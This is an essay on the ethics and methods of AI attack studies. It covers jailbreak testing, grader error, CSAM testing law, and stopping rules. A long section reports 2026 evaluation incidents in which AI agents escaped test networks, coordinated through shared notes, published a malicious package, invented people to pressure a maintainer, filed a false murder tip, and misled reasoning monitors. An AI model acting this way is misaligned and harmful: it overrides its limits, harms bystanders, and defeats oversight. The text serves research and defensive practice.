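The stand-in in the fourth plan can be any harmless task that a model has been told to refuse. For example, the researcher can use the API to tell a model never to reveal a recipe for smoked-pear soup, then test whether a jailbreak gets the model to reveal it. The attack will probably work more often on the stand-in than on harmful requests, because providers train their models specifically against abuse and may run separate filters for it, but they don't train models to protect soup recipes. The stand-in is therefore more useful for comparing two attacks than for estimating how often either one works on harmful requests.

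A harmless stand-in for a harmful task works better if it depends on the same ability. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes preliminary research by the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles and her collaborators. They used a child wearing glasses to test whether removing pictures of one subject from an image model's training data stops the model from combining that subject with others. The model could still produce the combination after about 94% of the training images for a concept such as children were filtered out. This is evidence, obtained without creating any abuse images, that filtering the data may not be enough to prevent them. It does not show whether a commercial product's other safeguards would also fail.

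WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release, announces a technique for checking whether a model has a harmful ability without having it generate anything. The release presents the technique as a response to open models that people adapt to make illegal content. Researchers who can reach a service only through its chat box may not be able to use the technique.

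A researcher can also limit each answer to, for example, 30 words. She can then see whether the model has started to comply without collecting the full text. But a model may start to comply and then refuse two sentences later, or go on to write something useless, so counting every such start as a success will overstate the danger.

Automatic grading spares people from reading the answers but introduces mistakes. Chen and colleagues ran two detectors and counted a success if either one flagged the content. Suppose that each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would flag 9.75%, so a perfectly safe service would appear to fail almost one time in ten. If the researcher knows how often her grader is wrong, she can correct for it:

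true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches. If the observed rate is 40%, the false alarm rate is 10% and the detection rate is 90%, the true rate is 37.5%. People still have to read some answers to measure those error rates, but they can read a random sample of 100 instead of all 3,000. The readers should give informed consent.

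Deleting the answers reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't undo the graders' exposure to them or remove any copies in the provider's logs. It also stops other researchers from checking the grades. A sensible compromise is to keep the grades permanently and store the answers in encrypted form until a fixed date, such as six months after publication, then delete them.

### Material that is illegal to create

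These calculations do not apply to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An outside researcher may make no attempts to produce it unless the law where she works authorises her to do so.

According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), AI-generated abuse images can revictimise survivors of abuse, depict children whom nobody had abused before, and help offenders with grooming and extortion. Most of these harms depend on someone keeping or using the image, so they apply less to a sealed laboratory that deletes it at once. But the image may still involve a real child, because some image models have learned from pictures of real abuse, and a researcher cannot be sure that an output resembles nobody. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, hold that the harm is done as soon as the content exists, which would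 mean that deleting it cannot prevent the harm.

#### The United Kingdom

According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, creating, possessing or distributing CSAM was already illegal in Britain, including when AI generates it. Chatbot studies that produce only text could also break the law, because possessing anything that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children is an offence, and that could include a chatbot's answer.

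Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a legal defence. The defence would cover checking whether a tool was built to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime to break them, and charge fees. A researcher who relies on the Act alone could still face prosecution, because the government must first make the regulations and then authorise that particular tester.

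The possible defence extends beyond images of children to extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and guidance on abuse. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, argued for the wider power by saying that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail unless they test them. Large organisations are likely to do the testing. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online. A doctoral student would probably have to work with one of these organisations.

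Authorised testing can still cause harm. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports plans for a group of experts to help prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Lord Hanson discussing oversight and mandatory safeguards in the House of Lords. A good set of conditions would include a maximum number of outputs, since the thousandth image may add little to a study even when generating it is legal.

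#### The United States

US federal law has no equivalent scheme. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes attacking AI models with CSAM as illegal in the United States, even when the material is simulated. Mithani reported in September 2025 that no federal protection existed for companies or researchers who test for CSAM. Arkansas law had made an exception for such testing, but that does not protect anyone from federal prosecution.

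A ruling in August 2026 complicated the law but did little to help testers. In *United States v. Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court about a man accused of making abuse images with the image generator Stable Diffusion. As News Radio KOTA's *Appeals court delivers unsettling ruling* (2026) reports, the court considered itself bound by Supreme Court precedent to protect his possession of the images. That precedent concerns obscene material in a person's own home, and possessing images of actual children is a crime there too. The charges of producing and distributing the images survived. A researcher who runs a jailbreak test produces the material, usually in an office, so she would be unwise to rely on the case. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law, which could remove even the limited protection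 for possession.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed that Congress pass a narrow safe harbour. According to Mithani, she sees a public letter from the Justice Department or an executive order as possible alternatives, but a later administration could withdraw either. The protection could cover only a company's employees and contractors, to stop offenders from posing as testers. That would be a sensible safeguard, but it would exclude independent researchers, who are often the most willing to publish embarrassing results.

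#### Producing it by accident

Researchers can come across CSAM without looking for it. One of the five categories in *CREST-Search* was sexual content, and the study's software checked the text and images on the pages that the models cited. A program that saves such pages automatically could store an illegal image before anyone sees it. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving out sexual content, or by recording only the page's address and letting a specialist organisation check the page. They should take legal advice before the study, because even keeping an image as evidence may be an offence.

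### Real attackers have no budget

One objection to these limits is that criminals ignore them. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that people who test for CSAM are working "with one hand tied behind their backs" while their adversaries are not. A study that stops after 300 prompts may falsely reassure the public about a service that somebody will attack a million times.

A researcher can estimate the risk from a common flaw without making as many attempts as an attacker might. If three of 300 independent attempts succeed, the best estimate of the success rate is 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. The researcher can publish this calculation instead of sending another 700 prompts, but she should add that it assumes independent attempts and that an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

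The objection is much stronger for rare flaws. After 300 refusals, the researcher cannot rule out a success rate of one in 10,000, and an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding. If the output is working instructions for a weapon, one success may be enough to cause a disaster. The researcher would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding such a flaw. Those attempts would produce only about three harmful outputs, but these could be very dangerous, and so many attempts would put a heavy load on the service.

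A search that large is a job for the provider or testers it has vetted, because the provider can keep the output on separate computers. An independent researcher can still ask the provider how many attempts it made and how many succeeded, and report whether it answered.

For CSAM, the objection is a good argument for a law that lets qualified people test, as Britain has begun to do, but it doesn't justify a researcher creating the images without such a law.

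## Tests in which AI agents act on real sites

A researcher who sends 300 jailbreak prompts knows roughly what her study will do to a service, because she wrote the prompts. She knows much less if she runs an AI agent 300 times, because the agent chooses its own actions and can take thousands in one run. Suppose the researcher in Leeds wants to know which restaurants serve smoked-pear soup. If she writes a fixed script, she can check beforehand that it will open forty menus and stop. An agent with the same goal may read the menus, but it may also send enquiries to the owners or book a table.

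Before the run, the researcher has to decide which sites the agent may reach, what it may do there and when it must finish. She also has to enforce these limits. Blocking a connection prevents a forbidden action unless the agent finds a way round the block, whereas an instruction only makes the action less likely.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported tests in which agents had acted on outsiders' systems. Most were cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent tries to break into an invented target. The testers had switched off some of the public products' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Different testers had assumed that the network was closed, that the target was fictional, that the model would stay within the limits of the test or that someone was watching.

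### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in exploiting flawed software. OpenAI meant to limit their internet access to a company-run store of software packages, but the models found previously unknown flaws in the store and used it to reach the open internet.

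The agents were looking for answers to their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also left notes for one another in the package store, so agents in other runs could use a weakness that one agent had found.

The attacks did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct answer. They had read that the grader also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept attacking to find a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check.

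The tests relied on a closed network, but the network was not closed. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw that nobody knew about, but it had several warnings that agents were getting out. In late May, an internal team saw an agent with internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised staff that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised store offline. It fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

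The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents had been doing with the store. The restart is still much harder to defend than the original design, because by then OpenAI had evidence that its models could get past the barrier and was not monitoring these runs for another escape.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

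Anthropic was running these models in test environments built by a supplier called Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet, so the models could reach it without escaping. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access.

In four of the runs, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real site, and took credentials from it. It also got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Checking the name beforehand would have revealed the overlap, and a closed network would have kept the model from reaching the real site.

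In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

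On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its July search had missed the transcripts, which the company found while assembling files for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The September account also mentioned that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records in one of the July incidents, which made that incident look worse.

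### AISI's permitted internet access

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a challenge that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

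In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The maintainer was in much the same position as the Linux maintainers whom Wu and Lu deceived, except that nobody at UK AISI had decided to deceive anyone. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the maintainer still had to spend time dealing with the invented people.

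AISI had assumed the model would stay in scope. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because such an instruction had not clearly seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied to the agent that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

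Agents went out of scope in about 8% of AISI's runs, compared with six of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%) in Anthropic's July review. These rates are weak evidence about which models are safer, because the tasks differed and many of Anthropic's runs probably had no working connection. But the rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, so a team planning its own test can't assume that a low rate from another test will apply.

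### A false tip about a real murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described less serious cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

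Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through an online form. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and the form was on one of them. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

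Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company said that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip could well count as destructive, so the model may have broken the rules. But software can enforce a ban on all submissions much more easily than a rule that depends on the meaning of "destructive".

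Nobody had asked this model to attack anything, and nobody had checked what a visitor could do on the randomly chosen sites. Anthropic could have run the same test on saved copies of the pages, where the model would have filled in the same form without the text reaching a live site.

### How long it took to notice

| Incident | Began | Tester noticed | Tester halted testing | Affected parties heard |
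|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 10–11 July | 19 July | Began stopping runs the same day | 20 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 23 July | 27 July, except one it had not yet reached |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | Run already over | By 9 September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within about an hour of the alert | GitHub before 4 August |
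| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Run already over | By 9 October |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) cites a local television station for the date when Anthropic found the police tip. By that date, 72 days had passed.

All the testers stopped quickly once they understood what they had found, but they were much slower to detect it, and outsiders often did better. Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, and the open-source maintainer rejected the malicious code. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing, so testers cannot rely on victims to alert them.

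AISI was the fastest, partly through luck. Its general security monitoring flagged the traffic because an agent had used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself, and a less conspicuous agent might have gone on for longer.

Even AISI's one-hour response would have been too slow for the PyPI package, which reached 15 systems in about that time. Publishing something or sending a message can cause harm immediately, so a monitor has to block such actions before they happen.

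### Did the model think it was in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. It argued as follows:

1. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.
2. The model therefore took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise.
3. The exercise consisted of attacking systems.
4. So the fault lay mainly with the set-up.

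By September, the company no longer accepted the second step. It had inferred what the models believed from their written reasoning, and it acknowledged that this was too little evidence for such a strong claim.

To test the claim, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued the task recklessly.

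The defence of honest mistake never fitted Opus 4.7 well, because the model's reasoning correctly identified the target as a real company. The model assumed that the company was part of the exercise and hardly ever checked. The research model that stopped is a better example of an honest mistake, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

AISI's follow-up study of its own incident found something similar. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 in a simulation, from the point just before it submitted the malicious code, and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, the model still attacked in every sample, even though it generally said when asked separately that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked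 in only 3 of 25 samples.

A plain prohibition therefore worked far better than giving the model facts that implied it should stop. But it still failed 12% of the time, which is too often for a test run hundreds of times. The reruns were simulations, so a model that called them simulations was correct, and they cannot settle what Mythos 5 "believed" in July. They do make it unlikely that correcting a false belief would have stopped it.

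The July defence, if true, would have excused the model but strengthened the case against the testers, because they supplied the false belief. If an instructor wrongly tells a trainee that a rifle is loaded with blanks, the trainee may have a good excuse for firing it, but the instructor does not.

### Who is responsible

Three parties can prevent such an incident. The evaluator decides to run the test, the supplier builds the environment, and the developer trains the model and controls which safeguards others may switch off. OpenAI filled all three roles in the Hugging Face case. In Anthropic's July incidents, Anthropic was the evaluator and the developer, and Irregular was the supplier. AISI evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI in its own research environment.

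The evaluator should bear the main responsibility, because nothing happens until it starts the run. It can also make the easiest check, which is to try loading a public webpage from the test machine. This takes a few seconds and would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic broadly accepts this and says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone.

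Despite that generosity, the supplier should share responsibility. Irregular chose the company name that belonged to a real website, and another of its customers had a similar incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were also given internet access by mistake in a test with Irregular, and broke into a real site with the same name as a fictional company. A supplier's mistake can recur wherever it reuses an environment, so it should check the names and connections itself rather than leave that to each customer. The published accounts do not show which company caused the misunderstanding about internet access, and neither company caught it.

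The developer is responsible for how the model behaves, and can evidently reduce harmful behavior. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same faults in earlier models, but its tests before release did not reveal how serious they were in Mythos 5.

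AISI can fairly point to that, but evaluators test new models because nobody knows what they will do, so surprise is a weak excuse. In a later post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI itself says that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves well.

It is more reasonable to hold evaluators responsible for their precautions than for every bad outcome. The stricter standard could discourage testing and deprive the public of one of its few independent checks on AI companies. If an evaluator verified the isolation and watched the run, but an agent still escaped through an unknown flaw, the evaluator should help to clean up but has done little wrong. OpenAI was arguably close to that position when its agents first got out in May, but not when it restarted the tests in July.

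### The new safeguards and what they cost

AISI used to allow internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests but now requires a justification. Under similar rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should have no internet access by default and should verify the isolation before every evaluation. Anthropic announced in October that it had switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

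A real attacker can use the internet, so a test without internet access may understate what a model can do. Testers can copy software and manuals into the test environment beforehand, but they have to guess what the agent will need.

An allow-list names the addresses an agent may contact and blocks all others. AISI is building detailed network controls of this general kind. But an allow-list gives little protection if agents can publish on one of the allowed sites. GitHub and PyPI are obvious sites to allow, yet Mythos 5 used them to target the maintainer and release its package. A better list would let agents download from such sites but not post to them. OpenAI's package store was in effect an allow-list with one entry, so testers also have to assume that an agent will attack whatever they leave open.

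When testers block uploads, they never see what an agent would have published. They can recover most of that information by setting up a dummy registry inside the closed network, where the agent can upload without reaching anyone.

Anthropic now runs a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

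OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitor using what it had learned from the incident. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tried a new one on its own incidents, and it missed the PyPI case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's rules for partners therefore cover actions and network traffic as well as reasoning.

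Monitoring also affects the results. Counting every interrupted run as a failure makes the model look less capable than it is, and dropping those runs removes the ones in which it was most inventive. Testers should report the number of interrupted runs separately.

Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone has misconfigured the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. However, a test that states the limits can't show whether an agent would respect unstated ones. This matters because ordinary users rarely list everything an agent must not do, but testers can study it in a closed environment.

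**Tasks that an agent can solve or abandon** The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes during the incident. AISI and Anthropic now want testers to confirm that a task has a solution. This would exclude problems with no known solution, which are some of the best for finding the limits of a very capable model.

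Testers could keep some of those problems if they gave the agent a way to stop and report that it is stuck. Anthropic said that in the January incident the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Some agents will give up too early if they are able to stop, but testers can count those cases.

The researcher in Leeds needs only a simple version of these measures. She can let her agent read restaurant websites, block everything it tries to send, and put a copy of a booking form on her own domain. If the agent fills in the form, she learns that it would have booked a table, and no restaurant has to hold one.

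### Telling the people affected

The testers have also promised more openness. In September, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. OpenAI commissioned an independent investigation from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and Anthropic and AISI arranged for METR to review their incidents. These commitments are voluntary. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the October cases that involved government websites and notified each agency, but this does not show that the White House requires such reports.

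Testers should tell an affected party as soon as they can identify it, even if they can't yet explain what happened. A public report months later is of little use to a company whose passwords an agent has taken. Anthropic identified its three July incidents by Friday 24 July and contacted the organisations on the Monday. A weekend is short compared with the three months since April, but the owners could have started changing their credentials on the Friday. OpenAI did better, contacting Hugging Face the day after its alert.

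Police in Philadelphia called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and at most another 11 to tell them, so reporting it faster once it was found would have made little difference. To find it much sooner, someone would have had to check the logs in July.

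## When an attack study should stop

The companies in the 2026 agent incidents stopped their tests because something had gone wrong. Most attack studies never get such a clear signal, so the researchers have to decide when they have enough. Before the study begins, they should write a stopping rule, which states the condition under which testing will end. Otherwise they will make the decision after months of work, when a few more results would look good in the paper.

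### Five reasons to stop

A site owner's objection to a test binds researchers more strictly than the AI provider's does, so the table lists the two separately.

| Reason to stop | How strictly it binds | What can justify going on |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers have proved their claim | Strictly, if another attempt could harm anyone | A separate question that was already in the plan |
| More data cannot change the conclusion | Strictly, if another attempt could harm anyone | A separate question that was already in the plan |
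| The test has affected a bystander, or private data has appeared | Absolutely | Nothing, though a changed test may start later |
| A site owner objects | Absolutely | The owner's agreement |
| The provider objects | The researchers pause, then weigh the objection | A result the public needs, and no danger to third parties |
| Somebody is fixing or exploiting the flaw | The researchers pause and report what they know | A request from the people working on the fix |

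Whether the researchers have proved a claim depends on its wording. If the claim is that a review on a Leeds forum can reach ChatGPT's answers, the first answer that mentions Quillfeather's proves it. Leaving the review up for another week would show how long it keeps appearing in answers, but that is a different claim and needs its own justification.

The rule about stopping a study to protect bystanders must have no exceptions, because bystanders never agreed to take part and usually can't complain. A researcher who stops unnecessarily loses only a few days. AISI halted its agent test within about an hour of an alert.

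Even a stopping rule with no exceptions needs a sensible trigger. If the plan predicted three stray visits to the test page, the third visit is no reason to stop. But if a stranger asks on the forum when Quillfeather's opens, that person believes the restaurant is real, and the researcher should take the page down that day. The researcher has to answer the stranger even though the experiment has stopped.

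If the provider fixes the vulnerability partway through a study, the overall success rate becomes misleading. Suppose a jailbreak works in 8 of the first 20 attempts, the provider then blocks it, and the next 30 attempts fail. The overall rate of 16% describes neither the old service nor the new one. The researcher should report the first 20 attempts separately and treat any test of the fix as a new study.

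If criminals are already using the flaw, they have proved that it works. More test prompts would only give the provider's staff extra alerts to sort through while they deal with a real attack.

### When the provider objects

A company may object to a study because the test endangers its customers or because the results are embarrassing, and researchers can rarely tell which from the company's first email.

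In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Within days, the commission wrote to Facebook that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. That removed one of Facebook's reasons, although a company can have privacy concerns beyond those a settlement requires it to address.

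If the company objects to a test, the researcher should pause at once, perhaps for a week, because the company may know something she doesn't. For example, her prompts might be slowing the service for other customers. She can ask whom the test endangers and what change would protect them. If the company names a real danger, she should change the test or end it. If it gives no reason, or one that concerns only its reputation, she may resume under the conditions that originally justified the test. She should end the test if the company closes her account.

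Sometimes a company will have a good reason for asking a researcher to stop but be unable to share it, for example because it is secretly investigating attackers who are using the same flaw. The company could explain the reason in confidence to someone both sides trust, such as a member of the researcher's ethics board, who would tell the researcher only whether the reason was sound.

A company's objection should not decide what happens to the results. If the company objects after 30 of 50 planned attempts, the researcher can publish the results of those 30 and explain why the study ended early. If ending a study also meant withdrawing its findings, companies could hide embarrassing flaws by objecting early. During the disclosure process, the company can still ask the researcher to delay publication until a set date while it repairs the flaw.

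### Rules from medicine and computer security

Clinical trials have the most developed stopping rules. Before a large trial begins, its statisticians decide what results would end it early because the treatment clearly works, clearly harms people or has no realistic chance of showing a benefit. An independent monitoring committee reviews the interim results at planned times, while the doctors running the trial usually don't see them.

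In July 2002, a US trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women ended after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. The number of breast cancers had crossed a boundary set in advance, and the monitoring board judged that the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

An attack study could use a much smaller version of the committee. A colleague from another research group, who is not an author of the paper, could see the running count of harmful outputs and any complaints. She could halt the study, and the researchers could not overrule her. This might take her an hour a week.

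The comparison with medicine favours stopping attack studies earlier than drug trials. Ending a drug trial too soon can deprive patients of a treatment that works, so a committee has to weigh that risk against the harm of continuing too long. People targeted in an attack study don't benefit from the attack itself, as when a diner in Leeds is sent to a restaurant that does not exist.

Computer security has a simpler standard of minimal proof. Under the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) template for federal agencies' vulnerability disclosure policies, outside testers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm it exists. They must stop and report once they have confirmed the flaw or come across sensitive data, including personal details, financial information and trade secrets. They may not copy data out or use the flaw to move into other systems.

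Stopping once a flaw is proven works well for a break-in, where one successful entry is proof. It is harder to apply this rule to a jailbreak that works only some of the time. One success proves that the jailbreak can work, but a provider may reasonably want to know whether it works one time in three or one time in a thousand. In that case, the researcher has to say in advance how many successes amount to proof.

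### Stopping at the fifth success

Suppose the researcher in Leeds has a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write abusive messages to Quillfeather's invented chef. She wants to show that it works more than 4% of the time. She plans up to 50 attempts and decides that five successes will be enough evidence to stop. If the true rate were 4%, she would get five or more successes in 50 attempts only about one time in 20.

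Once she has five successes, the remaining attempts can't take them away, so she can stop. Waiting for r successes at a true success rate of p takes, on average,

r / p

attempts. If the true rate is 40%, that is 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 attempts. She ends up with 5 abusive messages, whereas all 50 attempts would have produced about 20.

She can also stop early if the claim fails. After 46 refusals, at most four of the 50 attempts can succeed, and the claim needs five. If the true success rate is 1%, the 46th refusal comes after about 46.5 attempts on average, so stopping there avoids only about 3.5 attempts, nearly all of which would have been refused.

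The cost of stopping early is a biased estimate. The obvious estimate of the success rate is r / n, where n is the number of attempts she made. But she always stops just after a success, when the tally looks its best. At a true rate of 40%, r / n averages about 45%. The correction is

estimated rate = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

If the fifth success comes on attempt 12, the estimate is therefore 4/11, or 36%, instead of 5/12, or 42%. If she reaches 50 attempts with fewer than five successes, she divides the number of successes by 50.

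The correction is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. If the fifth success comes on attempt 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 69%. That is enough to show that the jailbreak works more than 4% of the time, but the range is too wide to determine which of two chatbots is safer.

The saving also depends on grading each answer before sending the next prompt. If she sends ten prompts at a time and grades them together, she will make about 17 attempts and get nearly 7 abusive messages on average. If she runs all 50 overnight, the rule saves nothing. The arithmetic also assumes that attempts are independent, which repeated tries at one prompt often are not.

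### Checking the results too often

The five-success rule is safe because the researcher fixed it beforehand and set the threshold for all 50 attempts. Repeated checks without such a rule lack this safeguard.

Suppose a researcher compares two jailbreaks that work equally well. If she tests for a difference once, after collecting all the data, at the usual 5% significance level, she has a 5% chance of a false positive. If she instead tests after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as she finds a significant difference, that chance rises to about 14%. Five independent tests would raise it to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but each of her tests includes the data from the earlier ones, so their false positives tend to overlap.

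Trial statisticians deal with this by making each check stricter. With five evenly spaced checks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the total risk of a false positive near 5%. Another method sets a much stricter threshold, such as 0.1%, for the early checks and leaves the final test almost unchanged. A study that runs to the end then needs somewhat more attempts to have the same chance of detecting a real difference. If each success produces something harmful, the possibility of stopping early is often worth the extra attempts.

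Checks for harm don't need this adjustment. The colleague who monitors the study can look for complaints every hour, because stopping a test for harm doesn't require claiming a discovery.

### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

Cathedral is a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's former cost-cutting office. In October 2026, it disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems during a test under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. The fullest summary of the Washington Post's reporting on the case is 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

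Anthropic says that Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral then turned to commercial products that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales, and says its agents broke in through them in less than 12 hours. Both timings can be true, but a headline with only the 12-hour figure leaves out the failed attempts.

#### What the agents reached

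According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents got access to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that those systems held business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

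#### When Cathedral had enough proof

By the minimal-proof standard, Cathedral probably had enough evidence the first time an agent opened a system that should have been closed to it. A list of folder names would have been enough to show the agent had access. Under the CISA template, testers must also stop when they encounter sensitive data. The template does not govern Anthropic's programme, but it is a useful comparison. Salary details are plainly sensitive, so a tester who sees them should stop even if she has not finished.

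Cathedral says it kept access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. That could be true if the agents used several separate flaws, since each flaw needed its own proof and one record per flaw might account for the whole list. But the public accounts give neither the number of flaws nor the number of records the agents opened. Without those figures, the variety of the data suggests that the agents went further than they needed to.

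A tester could also argue that companies ignore an open folder but act when they see a payslip. There is some truth in this, but she can ask the company to put a dummy payslip in the folder and fetch that instead.

Agents make the problem worse. A person who stumbles on a payroll file can close it, but an agent may open hundreds of files before anyone reads its log. Testers therefore have to build the stopping point into the software, for instance by letting an agent list files but not open them.

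#### Two accounts

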